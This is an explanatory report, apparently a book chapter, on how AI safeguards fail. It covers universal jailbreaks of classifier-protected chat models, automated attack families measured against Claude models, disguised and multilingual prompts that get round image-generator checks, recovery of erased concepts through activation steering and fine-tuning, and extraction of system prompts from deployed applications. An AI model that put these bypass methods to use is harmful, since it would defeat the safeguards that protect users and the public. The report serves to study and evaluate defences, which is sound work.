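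In February 2026 the institute also published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, which reports an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks against the strongest classifiers in commercial use. It concludes that judging each interaction separately isn't enough and that defenders must also monitor across many interactions.

Testers in Anthropic's classifier contests had permission to keep going for hundreds of thousands of queries. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a company would detect a customer doing the same thing, or one person doing it through many accounts.

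### What OpenAI's testers found

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it called the model's safeguards its strongest to date. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. According to The Decoder, the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acts on its own over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final version.

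The next model, GPT-5.6, has more layers of defence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers, similar to Anthropic's probes, on the two larger versions, Sol and Terra. When the model's activations suggest that harmful content is coming, software pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether to continue or block it. A fast classifier also screens every conversation for biology and cybersecurity topics and passes any matches to a reasoning model trained on OpenAI's rules. OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. They also block some harmless work, so users can retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model.

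On a deliberately difficult set of examples, this monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk cases in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. OpenAI trained the model's biology refusals separately from the monitors, so that the two would be less likely to fail on the same requests. On the most severe biology prompts, Sol itself gave unsafe answers 5.7% of the time. If the monitors missed 5.2% of those, independently, the combined failure rate would be

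0.057 × 0.052 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

OpenAI measured the two rates on different examples, so this is only a rough guide. Attackers also search specifically for requests on which both layers fail.

OpenAI ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100, a chip for training AI. It then tested the most effective jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. Defenders therefore can't count on the loss of ability that Anthropic's team measured under its two disguises. With the safeguards running, the same jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI added further protections, though that last result applies only to this jailbreak.

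AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI repaired the system between them. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. The testers could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and its verdicts in real time. A real attacker would have none of this information and would probably need longer. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that AISI reported before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model, and says it aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort.

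Cybersecurity may be harder to guard than biology. OpenAI wants its models to help people find and fix flaws in their own software, and much of that work looks the same as preparing an attack. The monitor's lower score in cybersecurity is consistent with this explanation, though the two sets of examples may not have been equally hard.

OpenAI put more work into the GPT-6 models' own refusals, which produced the jump in refusals on its cyber jailbreak tests. Bao (2026), writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn about OpenAI's October system card, reports that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every level of attacker effort OpenAI tried.

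The trend then partly reversed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI found jailbreak resistance had worsened in both models. OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse, but this made up for only part of the loss. OpenAI also rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level GPT-5.6 had not reached, so a successful bypass could now do more damage.

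SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, caught one lapse before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that, with its biology classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. Early versions of GPT-6 Astra had refused under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported the lapse, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test. Versions with all the production safeguards had refused every time.

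Defence in depth worked as intended here, since the classifiers compensated for a model that had stopped refusing. The result also suggests that the lapse came from training that OpenAI could redo rather than from a fundamental limit. But the test shows little about determined attackers, because the model had failed on requests that needed no disguise.

### Three Claude models under automated attack

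Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, put 7,826 harmful requests to Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The study tested four families of attack and shows which methods still work.

Static disguises change a request in a fixed way, such as by encoding it, putting it in cipher, splitting it up, or wrapping it in a standard role-play. In persuasion, an attacking model rewrites the request once, without feedback, using an argument that might sway a person. In repeated refinement, the attacking model revises the request after each refusal, using the refusal as feedback. Tree search does the same with several versions at once and drops the weak ones. Repeated refinement and tree search are the adaptive attacks.

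| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated refinement | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

These rates are per attempt, but what counts as an attempt differs between rows. A tree search counts as one attempt however many prompts it uses, while static disguises had six attempts at each request. Static disguises could have succeeded on at most 1.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of requests to Fable 5, still far less often than tree search. The figures for repeated refinement cover only some of the harm categories, and fewer for Fable 5 than for Opus 4.8.

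A scoring model flagged apparent successes during the attacks, and the panel of five judge models examined only those. Successes that the scorer missed never reached the panel, so the rates are probably somewhat low. The judges' verdicts also varied a lot, with OpenAI's judge rating 66.5% of the flagged answers harmful and Google's only 20.0%. Fable 5 did best whether Franco required one vote or all five. Fable 5.1 did worst when at least three votes were required, but Opus 4.8 did worst when one or two were enough.

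The total numbers of harmful answers understate the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, because Fable 5.1 faced only two families of attack, tree search and persuasion. On those two families, Fable 5 gave 426 confirmed harmful answers, about a third as many as Fable 5.1, and Opus 4.8 gave 902.

Fable 5's advantage came partly from empty replies. It returned them for 44% of these prompts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. When Franco recalculated the rates using only attempts that drew a non-empty reply, tree search succeeded at similar rates against all three models: 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. An empty reply withholds ransomware as effectively as a refusal does. But the study included no harmless requests, so it didn't measure how often Fable 5 also returned empty replies to honest users.

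Persuasion, however, still succeeded among attempts that drew a reply, 0.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the gap, and is more confident that the rate rose than about how much. A stronger attacker can't be the whole explanation, because on child safety the success rate of tree search fell from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1. Anthropic had apparently strengthened the child safety defences while those against persuasion weakened.

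The attacks that worked usually worked early. Of Fable 5's 477 apparent successes under tree search, 247 came at the first step. Franco did not model the safeguards of a finished product, such as output filters and account monitoring, which would lower all these rates. Even so, an attacking program that needs only a step or two takes little computing power to run against thousands of requests.

### The explanations of 2023, three years on

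Encodings and similar disguises often worked on GPT-4 in 2023, but by 2026 they had almost stopped working on the two Claude models tested with them. Wei and colleagues had described two problems, and mismatched generalization was the one that more training could clearly fix. Anthropic seems to have done much of that training.

The static disguises that failed also included set role-plays and other standard framings, which in 2023 were examples of competing objectives, so Franco's results don't divide neatly between the two explanations. The failed disguises were all fixed and well known, so a developer could train against them. The attacks that still worked exploited a weakness Franco calls "contextual, not lexical" by putting a harmful request into a new and plausible setting, such as a researcher's study or a company's security training.

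The term "competing objectives" describes these cases fairly well, because the model has to weigh helping a user who gives a good reason against the chance that the reason is false. More training could improve that judgment, and the large gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 shows how much room there is for improvement. Part of the problem would remain, because the model would still be unable to check whether the reason is true.

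Mismatched generalization also occurs between a model and the classifiers around it. AISI warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't. Probes are a promising defence because they use the capable model's own activations, so they don't depend on a weaker model to interpret the text.

Old tricks still work better on some companies' models than on others. Franco tested static disguises only on Claude models. In FAR.AI's tests, random combinations of mostly public techniques still produced universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker can therefore still reuse a known method by choosing a product on which it works.

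## Why image generators still produce restricted pictures

A company that sells an image generator needs software to check the user's words, the finished picture and, often, a photograph the user has uploaded. OpenAI and Google both publish documents about the safeguards on their image tools, and OpenAI's include measurements of how much protection some of these safeguards add.

### From request to picture

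Image generators learn from enormous collections of captioned pictures. As a first safeguard, developers filter these collections before training to keep some subjects out. Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro, for example, is built on Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists pornography, violence and child sexual abuse material among the things that Google filters out, case by case. Filtering leaves gaps because the collections are too large to check exhaustively. *VisualErase* (2026) points out that trained models can still produce explicit pictures, recognizable people and copyrighted styles. Filtering also can't stop a generator from combining two individually acceptable subjects into a restricted picture.

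When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture, the message goes to a chat model first. This model can refuse to start the image generator, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). Some services also have a language model rewrite a risky request in milder terms, as *PC^2* (2026) describes. If the request goes ahead, separate classifiers check the text and any uploaded picture, and can block either.

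The generator then draws the picture. OpenAI's older DALL·E generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little at each step, guided by the text. GPT-4o's image generator builds a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot writes one token after another. Another model then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI uses a reasoning model that it trained to apply its content rules, along with classifiers for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes an additional check that examines an uploaded picture together with the instruction for changing it, much as Anthropic's exchange classifier examines a question together with its answer.

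Google gives less detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), which covers Nano Banana Pro, lists data filtering, "conditional pre-training", supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and safety filters in the finished product. It doesn't explain what each step does or give any content safety results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) repeats the list for a newer model, again without results.

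Only some of these layers are safety training. The chat model's refusals come from safety training, as does the behaviour of ChatGPT's "thinking mode" for images, which OpenAI trained to turn a forbidden request into a picture that its rules allow. Google's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning probably count as well. Data filtering doesn't count, because it happens before training begins. The checks on prompts and finished pictures don't count either, because training the models that perform them, as OpenAI does, doesn't change what the generator can or will draw. Whenever a restricted picture reaches a user, the final check has failed, whatever happened in the earlier layers.

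### How much each layer adds

In 2025, OpenAI measured how much the chat model's refusals, which come from safety training, add to the checks on prompts and pictures. It reran, with and without refusals, thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get forbidden pictures from GPT-4o. With only the checks, the service broke OpenAI's rules in 4.5% of cases. Refusals lowered that to 2.9%, but raised the share of permitted requests that the service wrongly turned down from 5.9% to 14.4%. On prompts modelled on real use, refusals made little difference, with violations falling from 7.1% to 6.8% and wrongful refusals rising from 0.4% to 0.7%.

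OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, breaks the results down more finely by safety check. OpenAI used prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and a grading model judged each resulting picture ten times. OpenAI then counted how many of the violating pictures each check would have caught.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
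| Pictures that broke the rules | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Of those, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of those, caught by the picture check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of those, caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations missed by both, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Thinking mode produced less than a third as many violating pictures, which is a large success for safety training. Yet almost the same share of pictures broke the rules and escaped both checks. If the checks had missed only 3.9% of the violating pictures, as they did in standard mode, the final share in thinking mode would have been

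0.067 × 0.039 ≈ 0.0026, or 0.26%.

The actual figure was about three times that, probably because training eliminated the obvious violations, most of which the checks would have caught anyway, and left the doubtful cases that are difficult for every layer.

In September, OpenAI reported results by subject for Images 2.5. The main version showed users a violating picture for 1.09% of the adversarial prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, a difference small enough to be chance. On sexual prompts, the service blocked 89.1%, drew something acceptable for 10.4% and showed a violating picture for 0.52%. Its worst result was on requests for pictures that help with wrongdoing, where it showed a violating picture for 2.86% of prompts. On extremism, it blocked only 15.4% of prompts and drew something acceptable for the rest, but the percentages suggest that OpenAI tried only a few dozen.

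### Why pictures are harder to check than text

Politicians are ordinary subjects for pictures, and extremist flags appear in history lessons, but a realistic picture of a politician holding such a flag may be propaganda. A check that looks for either one alone will block many legitimate pictures or miss the harmful combination. OpenAI made such pictures harder to filter in 2025, when it began allowing pictures of adult public figures, which it had tried to block completely in DALL·E. It wanted to permit satire, history and political speech. It also allowed hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral settings, but whether a picture meets that condition may depend on a caption the user adds later.

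Harm can also depend on who is in the picture. The same pose may be acceptable for an invented adult but forbidden for a child or for a real person who hasn't agreed to it. A picture doesn't show whether someone consented, and a classifier can judge age only by appearance. OpenAI tested its age classifier on nearly 4,000 images. It recognized 97% of the realistic children, but one in five of the images it labelled as realistic children showed something else, often presumably a young-looking adult. OpenAI had set it to treat doubtful cases as children.

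An edited picture can look harmless even when the edit itself does harm. The Guardian tested this kind of edit in October 2026, after a far-right French politician posted a photograph of a Muslim woman altered to remove her hijab. For its tests, the newspaper used a picture of an AI-generated woman. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026), ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab when asked. Gemini refused on the grounds that it couldn't alter someone's appearance without consent, but it produced a picture of the woman without the hijab when reporters asked it to make her look more "western".

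The finished picture shows only a woman with uncovered hair, so a check on that picture alone would not detect the problem. The check would have to compare the picture with the original, or process the instruction with it, as OpenAI's newer check does. Gemini's first answer shows that some layer detected the problem, and its second shows that detection depended on the wording. ChatGPT and Grok may not have broken any rule, since the companies declined to comment on whether their policies forbid such edits.

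The prompt check and the generator are usually different models, so they can process the same words differently. The check may detect mainly names and familiar symbols, while the generator has learned from captions what a person looks like and can draw them from a description alone. AISI warned of the same mismatch between a capable chatbot and a weaker text monitor.

Restricted pictures are also harder to catch when users build them up through conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation* promotes refining a picture over several messages, with the model building on earlier text and images. A user can therefore change one detail at a time, so no single message describes the final picture, and a check on the latest message alone may find nothing wrong. The check on the finished picture is more useful here because it covers all the changes at once, but it still has to detect harm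 that may lie in the subject's identity or in the original photograph.

### Removing a concept from the generator

If a generator couldn't draw a subject at all, no wording of a request would produce it. Concept erasure tries to do this by changing a trained model so that it no longer draws a chosen subject but still draws everything else. It costs much less than filtering the training data again and training a new model.

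A diffusion model works by estimating the noise in a half-finished picture, and its estimate depends on the prompt. One common method, called ESD, fine-tunes the model so that its estimate for the unwanted word becomes

e₀ − η (e_c − e₀).

e₀ is the original model's estimate without any prompt, e_c is its estimate for the unwanted word, and the positive number η sets the strength of the change. The difference e_c − e₀ is what the word contributes to the picture. The edited model moves away from that contribution, so a prompt for the unwanted subject yields something else. Other methods alter the cross-attention layers, which connect words in the prompt to parts of the picture. Some do this with more training, and others calculate the new weights directly.

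These methods work fairly well against the words the developers had in mind. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) reports that prompts with a related meaning but different wording can bring back a removed concept. According to *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), removing a broad category left its narrower members in place in more than 80% of cases. For example, a model that could no longer draw "a vehicle" might still draw a bus. Removing the narrower concepts one after another worked better. Both problems can occur with ordinary text prompts.

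People who have a model's weights can recover removed concepts with inputs other than text prompts. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) tested concept-removal methods against two such inputs: a learned string of numbers that takes the place of a word, and starting noise calculated from an existing picture. Methods that held up well against text prompts largely failed against these inputs, and with full access to the model, the removed concept reappeared more than 90% of the time.

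Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, left both the prompts and the weights of the edited models alone and changed only their activations. They worked with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old open model, and tested six removal methods on 13 concepts. First they ran the original model on pairs of prompts that differed only in the target, such as a cat or a dog in the same scene, and recorded how its activations differed. From this they chose a few dozen features, or patterns of activation, that responded less strongly after removal, and combined them into a direction d. They then added it to the edited model's activations as the model drew new scenes:

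new activation = old activation + α d,

where α sets the strength. Arditi and colleagues had done much the same to chatbots when they added the refusal direction.

Bicycles came back in every picture with four of the five removal methods tested on them, according to an automatic detector. The direction taken from the original model brought nudity back in 48% to 77% of pictures, depending on the method, while random directions of the same size did so in at most 6%. Monet's style never returned, and Van Gogh's returned in at most 15% of pictures. Shi and colleagues caution that the direction may have supplied some of the missing content instead of reactivating content that remained in the edited model. Some pictures also showed only textures or parts of the concept. The experiment shows that the edited model could still use information about nudity when given it, but not that the model had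 kept the whole concept.

A removed concept can also return by accident. Developers often fine-tune an open image model to draw a particular person, product or style. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that such training can weaken or reverse removal. They traced part of the problem to attention heads, small units that pass information between parts of the network. The outputs of some heads barely change during fine-tuning, and in edited models these heads also ended up closer to their original outputs than others did. If removal depends on changing those heads, later training may undo it. They therefore left the stable heads unchanged and edited other parts of the model instead, which made the removal last better.

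This research shows that most concept removal methods, like safety training, change how a model responds to the prompts developers anticipated, and often leave much of its ability to draw the concept intact. The findings are less applicable to ChatGPT or Nano Banana Pro, whose users can't access the weights or activations. OpenAI's and Google's cards don't mention concept removal among their safeguards, and the other safeguards have more to catch when a generator can draw almost anything.

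### Two commercial generators under test

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated seven leading models in January, including two image generators, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5, the latter from the Chinese company ByteDance. The team began with 315 openly harmful prompts in eight categories, including violence, sexual content and disturbing images. If the service produced a picture, another model judged whether it was harmful.

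For the adversarial test, the team used two published methods of disguising a request. They tried each method on nudity, violence and hate, with 100 prompts per subject and one attempt per prompt. A different judge, xAI's Grok 4 Fast, rated the results. The table gives the share of prompts that produced a harmful picture.

| Test | Nano Banana Pro | Seedream 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, eight categories | 40.0% | 52.1% |
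| First disguise, average of three subjects | 3.0% | 14.3% |
| Second disguise: nudity | 25% | 12% |
| Second disguise: violence and gore | 25% | 19% |
| Second disguise: hate | 33% | 84% |
| Second disguise, average | 27.7% | 38.3% |

The figures for plain requests come from the report's summary. The main text implies 48% and 60%, so only the gap of about 12 percentage points between the two services is the same in both.

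These results don't show that disguising a request makes the services safer, because the plain requests covered more subjects and the judges were different. Among plain requests, the services failed most often on those for disturbing pictures (over 76%) and violent ones (over 69%). Companies permit a good deal of both. OpenAI, for example, generally allows violence in artistic or fictional pictures. Many of these "unsafe" results may therefore be pictures that nobody had tried to block, as in the Grok episode of January 2026.

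Ma and colleagues rank the two services on the adversarial test by "safe rate", which was 54.0% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 19.7% for ByteDance's Seedream. This exaggerates the difference because the rate leaves out refusals, which prevent harm just as acceptable pictures do. Under the second disguise, Seedream produced a smaller share of harmful pictures than Nano Banana Pro on nudity and violence, and a much larger share on hate.

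The two services also prevented harm in different ways. Under the second disguise, Nano Banana Pro refused only 2% of the requests for nudity but drew an acceptable picture for 73%. Google's system apparently reshapes many requests, perhaps because of its safety training, though a hidden step that rewrites prompts would look the same from outside. Seedream refused 58% of the nudity requests but only 11% of the hate requests. Its checks missed the other hate requests, and its generator drew harmful pictures for most of them.

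Some nudity got through when it appeared in a painterly style or as a small figure in the background. The check on the finished picture most likely failed in those cases, since the nudity was visible but such checks are best at detecting photographs and prominent figures. Both services also did badly on privacy and intellectual property in a third test, which the team based on Chinese regulations. Recognizing those violations requires information about who holds a right or has given permission, which the picture itself rarely contains.

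### Real politicians in invented scenes

*PC^2* tested whether OpenAI's services would make misleading political pictures of real people, using 240 prompts about 36 public figures. Each prompt described a scene that could serve as propaganda, such as an elected leader with an extremist symbol. The tests used GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 through ordinary web interfaces, and all three used the same image generator, gpt-image-1. Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* reports that the services blocked every prompt when it was written in plain English.

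The researchers then described the same scenes indirectly, in a mixture of languages. Up to 86% of the prompts succeeded on one system, and 68% and 76% on the other two. With a cruder version of the method, fewer than 32% succeeded on each system. The prompts still had to make the generator depict recognizable people, because a picture of an anonymous politician would be useless as propaganda.

The layer that read the request blocked the scenes when the request used familiar names and symbols but missed them in another form. This failure is the kind of mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described for text. Since all three systems used the same generator, the differences between their success rates probably come from the chat models or the checks around them. The final check also failed. The images it examined showed a recognizable leader and, in many cases, a recognizable symbol,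 but it also had to determine whether the combination was propaganda or permitted satire.

Help Net Security also reports that the researchers cut the success rate to between 14% and 18% by translating each prompt into the language most closely tied to its subject. A strict system instruction stopped every attack, but in some cases the service then also rejected every harmless political request in the test. A company that wants to permit political pictures couldn't use that instruction. The weakness persists partly because OpenAI has chosen to allow many similar pictures, though a check that understood requests better could presumably block more of the harmful ones without blocking harmless ones.

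### A prompt that named no forbidden subject

In June 2026 the BBC reported, in a story that MyJoyOnline republished, that ChatGPT could produce violent and sexualized pictures from a prompt that asked for neither. Mindgard, a British AI security company, had made the prompt by slightly altering one that people were sharing online to get funny pictures. With GPT-5.4 as the chat model, the resulting pictures included a dead young woman covered in blood, another woman tied up and gagged, and nudity. All the people in them were AI-generated adults. The BBC saw some of the pictures but didn't publish the prompt.

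Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that ChatGPT had chosen these subjects "of its own volition". A simpler explanation is that when an image request names no subject, the system supplies one from patterns in its training data. Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the problem, also believes the pictures reflect the training data. If he is right, stricter data filtering would help. But Mindgard had changed the joke prompt to get this result, and the new wording may have suggested a mood without naming a subject.

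The prompt check had very little to detect. A model added the violent or sexual subject later. If the chat model put it in the description it passed to the generator, its safety training failed. If the generator added it, the chat model may have worked as intended. The BBC's account fits both possibilities. In either case, the check on the finished picture should have caught the result, and it didn't. This check is harder to set because OpenAI's rules allow some gore and sexual content in artistic, news or scientific contexts, but the company treated these pictures as a problem it needed to fix.

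OpenAI was slow to respond. Mindgard reported the problem in May and received only an automated reply. The researchers think OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the change. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company added safeguards against what it called "this type of prompt". Mindgard said that further small changes to the wording still produced disturbing pictures. Fixes aimed at a prompt often fail this way, because there are many ways to write an instruction that mentions nothing forbidden. A better check on the finished pictures would work regardless of the wording, but simply making the existing check stricter would also block more pictures that OpenAI's rules permit.

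After OpenAI said it had fixed an earlier version of the problem, Mindgard also said it could still put real people's faces into nude pictures another way, and it showed the BBC a new example. Mindgard sells this kind of security testing, so it benefits from alarming results. That is a reason to discount Garraghan's prediction that more time would reveal worse pictures, but not the pictures reporters saw. The lack of a success rate in the BBC's report is a bigger gap in the evidence, because a prompt that works on most tries would point to a very different problem from one that works once in a hundred.

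In July, Mindgard told Axios that the same technique worked on Grok, which produced pictures of nude women and bloody body parts. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that Grok repeatedly refused when the journalists tried the prompt themselves. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Both accounts can be true, because if one attempt in twenty worked, a reporter who tried five times would have a 77% chance of getting only refusals.

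Those refusals show that Grok had some safeguard against the prompt, but it was unreliable, and nothing after it stopped the pictures that Mindgard obtained. It is less certain that all of those pictures broke a rule, because Grok's terms of service warn users that some requests may lead to sexual or violent material. Grok's developer, now called SpaceXAI, didn't respond to Axios.

Newer image generators still produce restricted pictures. In October 2026, gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* reported that security researchers had found a fairly consistent way to get nude pictures from recent OpenAI and Google models. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that Images 2.5 showed a violating picture for only about one in 200 adversarial sexual prompts. Both findings can be true because OpenAI tested its service on a fixed set of prompts, and attackers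 can try others.

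## Whether hidden instructions can be kept secret, and whether they need to be

A company can forbid ransomware or nude pictures without giving its model an example of either, but the model can follow a system prompt only if it has the full text. Every conversation therefore begins with the confidential text in the model's input, and only the model's own behaviour or a check outside the model keeps that text from the user.

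### Why a model gives its instructions away

Ordinary software can check a customer's password without displaying it, but a chatbot has no separate place for its instructions, which arrive in the same sequence of text as the visitor's messages. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) point out in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* that the labels marking the source of each message are only a convention.

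Wu, Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the architecture, which processes a developer's rules and a user's message in the same way. They propose adding a learned signal to every token to mark its source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, compares a model that treats all instructions alike to a computer that gives every program full control of the machine.

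The model also has to act on the prompt, which reveals some of it. If a bot answers every question about refunds with the same phone number, a visitor can guess the rule. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) lists prompt leakage among the main risks for applications built on language models. Its entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, says that attackers can almost certainly work out many of a prompt's restrictions just by using the product, even if they never see the exact wording.

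Models can also restate a text in many ways, such as translating, summarizing or encoding it. A rule against disclosure has to hold for all of them. This is another case of competing objectives, because developers also train models to help with these tasks.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, looked inside three open models for the point where a rule against disclosure loses its effect. They studied attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. The model computes a score for every earlier token and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

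weight of token i = e^(score of i) / Σ e^(score of j).

This conversion exaggerates differences. A token whose score is higher by 2 gets about 7.4 times the weight.

The team combined 10 system prompts, 100 instructions not to disclose them and 200 extraction requests, which made 200,000 tests for each model. For each test they calculated

defence share = A_def / (A_def + A_adv),

where A_def is the average attention on the tokens of the protective instruction and A_adv is the average on the tokens of the attacker's request. The share tended to be lower when the extraction succeeded, and the difference was already present at the first token of the reply. Yang and colleagues call this "attention drift". They think it arises because the request matches what the model is about to write slightly better than the protective instruction does, and the conversion into weights then magnifies the small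 advantage.

The early timing fits Qi and colleagues' finding that a reply's first few tokens largely decide whether a model refuses. But low attention to the rule could be either the reason the model complies or a sign that it is already complying. All three models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion weights.

### Checking whether an extracted prompt is real

A language model can easily generate a fake but plausible system prompt, so text that names the right company and lists sensible rules is weak evidence by itself that the real prompt has leaked.

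This doubt surrounded the first famous case. In February 2023, days after Microsoft announced a chat mode for its search engine Bing, a student named Kevin Liu published what seemed to be its instructions. They included the bot's internal name, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing it. An extract that Willison (2023) posted on 9 February also contains a rule that the bot should decline requests for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent".

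The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* warned that the bot might have invented all of the text Liu obtained. Liu agreed that a date in the text was odd, but said that the bot consistently recited similar text. A second student, Marvin von Hagen, then obtained the instructions by a different method (WinBuzzer, 2023), which made it much less likely that the bot had invented them. On 14 February, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that Liu's text was genuine, according to an Ars Technica report preserved in the AI Incident Database.

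Even a genuine prompt can mislead. Sydney's instructions gave 2021 as the limit of its knowledge. The Decoder inferred from this that Bing used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, although Microsoft had announced a next-generation model.

Companies seldom confirm a leak, so testers usually rely on repetition. If the same text comes back in several fresh conversations, the model is unlikely to have invented it at random. But the model could produce the same invention every time, or the text could be real but belong to something else. Willison, in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, describes how hard it was to verify the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of xAI's chatbot, in July 2025. One user reported that it refused to show its prompt, but the refusal may have been a display error. Another user obtained a text, but it may have been the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4,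 which Heavy could have found by searching the web. Willison concluded that nobody outside xAI could tell.

Independently collected copies are better evidence. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, took the prompts of 88 commercial products from six public collections and measured how far each one matched copies of the same product's prompt elsewhere:

overlap = 2 × (matching characters) / (length of one copy + length of the other).

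They found a second copy for 50 of the 88. The overlap was above 70% for 22 of these and at least 99% for 8. A low overlap doesn't prove a text is fake, because companies revise their prompts and some collectors also record descriptions of the model's tools. For example, one copy of the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 had 102,000 characters and another had 237,000. Even if the longer copy contained every word of the shorter one, the overlap would be only 60%.

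xAI publishes prompts for Grok, so extracted versions can be checked more directly against an official text. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that its extracted prompt for Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 for similarity of meaning to the published one. This is good evidence that the extraction was real, but a similarity score could easily miss a single changed rule.

A tester can also look for the prompt's effects. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's service for developers, without supplying any instructions. The model gave the right date, so some hidden text must have included it. Someone else had extracted a prompt that contained the date and set wordiness to 3 out of 10. When Willison asked the model for its wordiness setting, it gave a figure of about 3 out of 10. He thought the extracted text was probably accurate, but couldn't reproduce the extraction.

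### How often prompts leak

In June 2026, Yang and colleagues also published one of the largest tests of real products, covering 1,200 applications. They tested 200 on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. People build chatbots on these platforms largely by writing a system prompt for a model the platform supplies. The team collected extraction requests from public security communities and sent each one ten times to every application.

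The researchers asked the developer to confirm the text when they could. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten replies to the same request agreed and two researchers independently accepted the result.

By this standard, 1,064 applications (88.7%) leaked, with rates from 81.0% to 93.5% on the six platforms. Requiring seven successes in ten tries makes it less likely that rare failures will look common, as they can when any success among many tries counts. A request that succeeded half the time would meet the requirement only 17% of the time, so most of these applications must have revealed their prompts quite readily. An earlier study of 14,904 chatbots built on OpenAI's platform, which Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite, found 92.2% vulnerable.

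About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction not to disclose the prompt, so such instructions often fail. The team couldn't measure how much they help, because it could read only the prompts that leaked and didn't know how many of the other 136 applications had the same instruction.

Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked, in enough detail for someone to copy it. Far fewer exposed anything more dangerous: about 4.7% contained private documents, 2.9% contained the developer's personal details, such as a phone number or home address, and 1.6% (about 17 applications) contained credentials or similar secrets. The developer of one popular travel planner had put the access key for a mapping service in its prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense.

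All six platforms acknowledged the findings. Alibaba and Baidu rated them medium-severity vulnerabilities. OpenAI's general policy is that problems in a model's behaviour don't suit its bug bounty programme, because they are not individual bugs it can fix directly.

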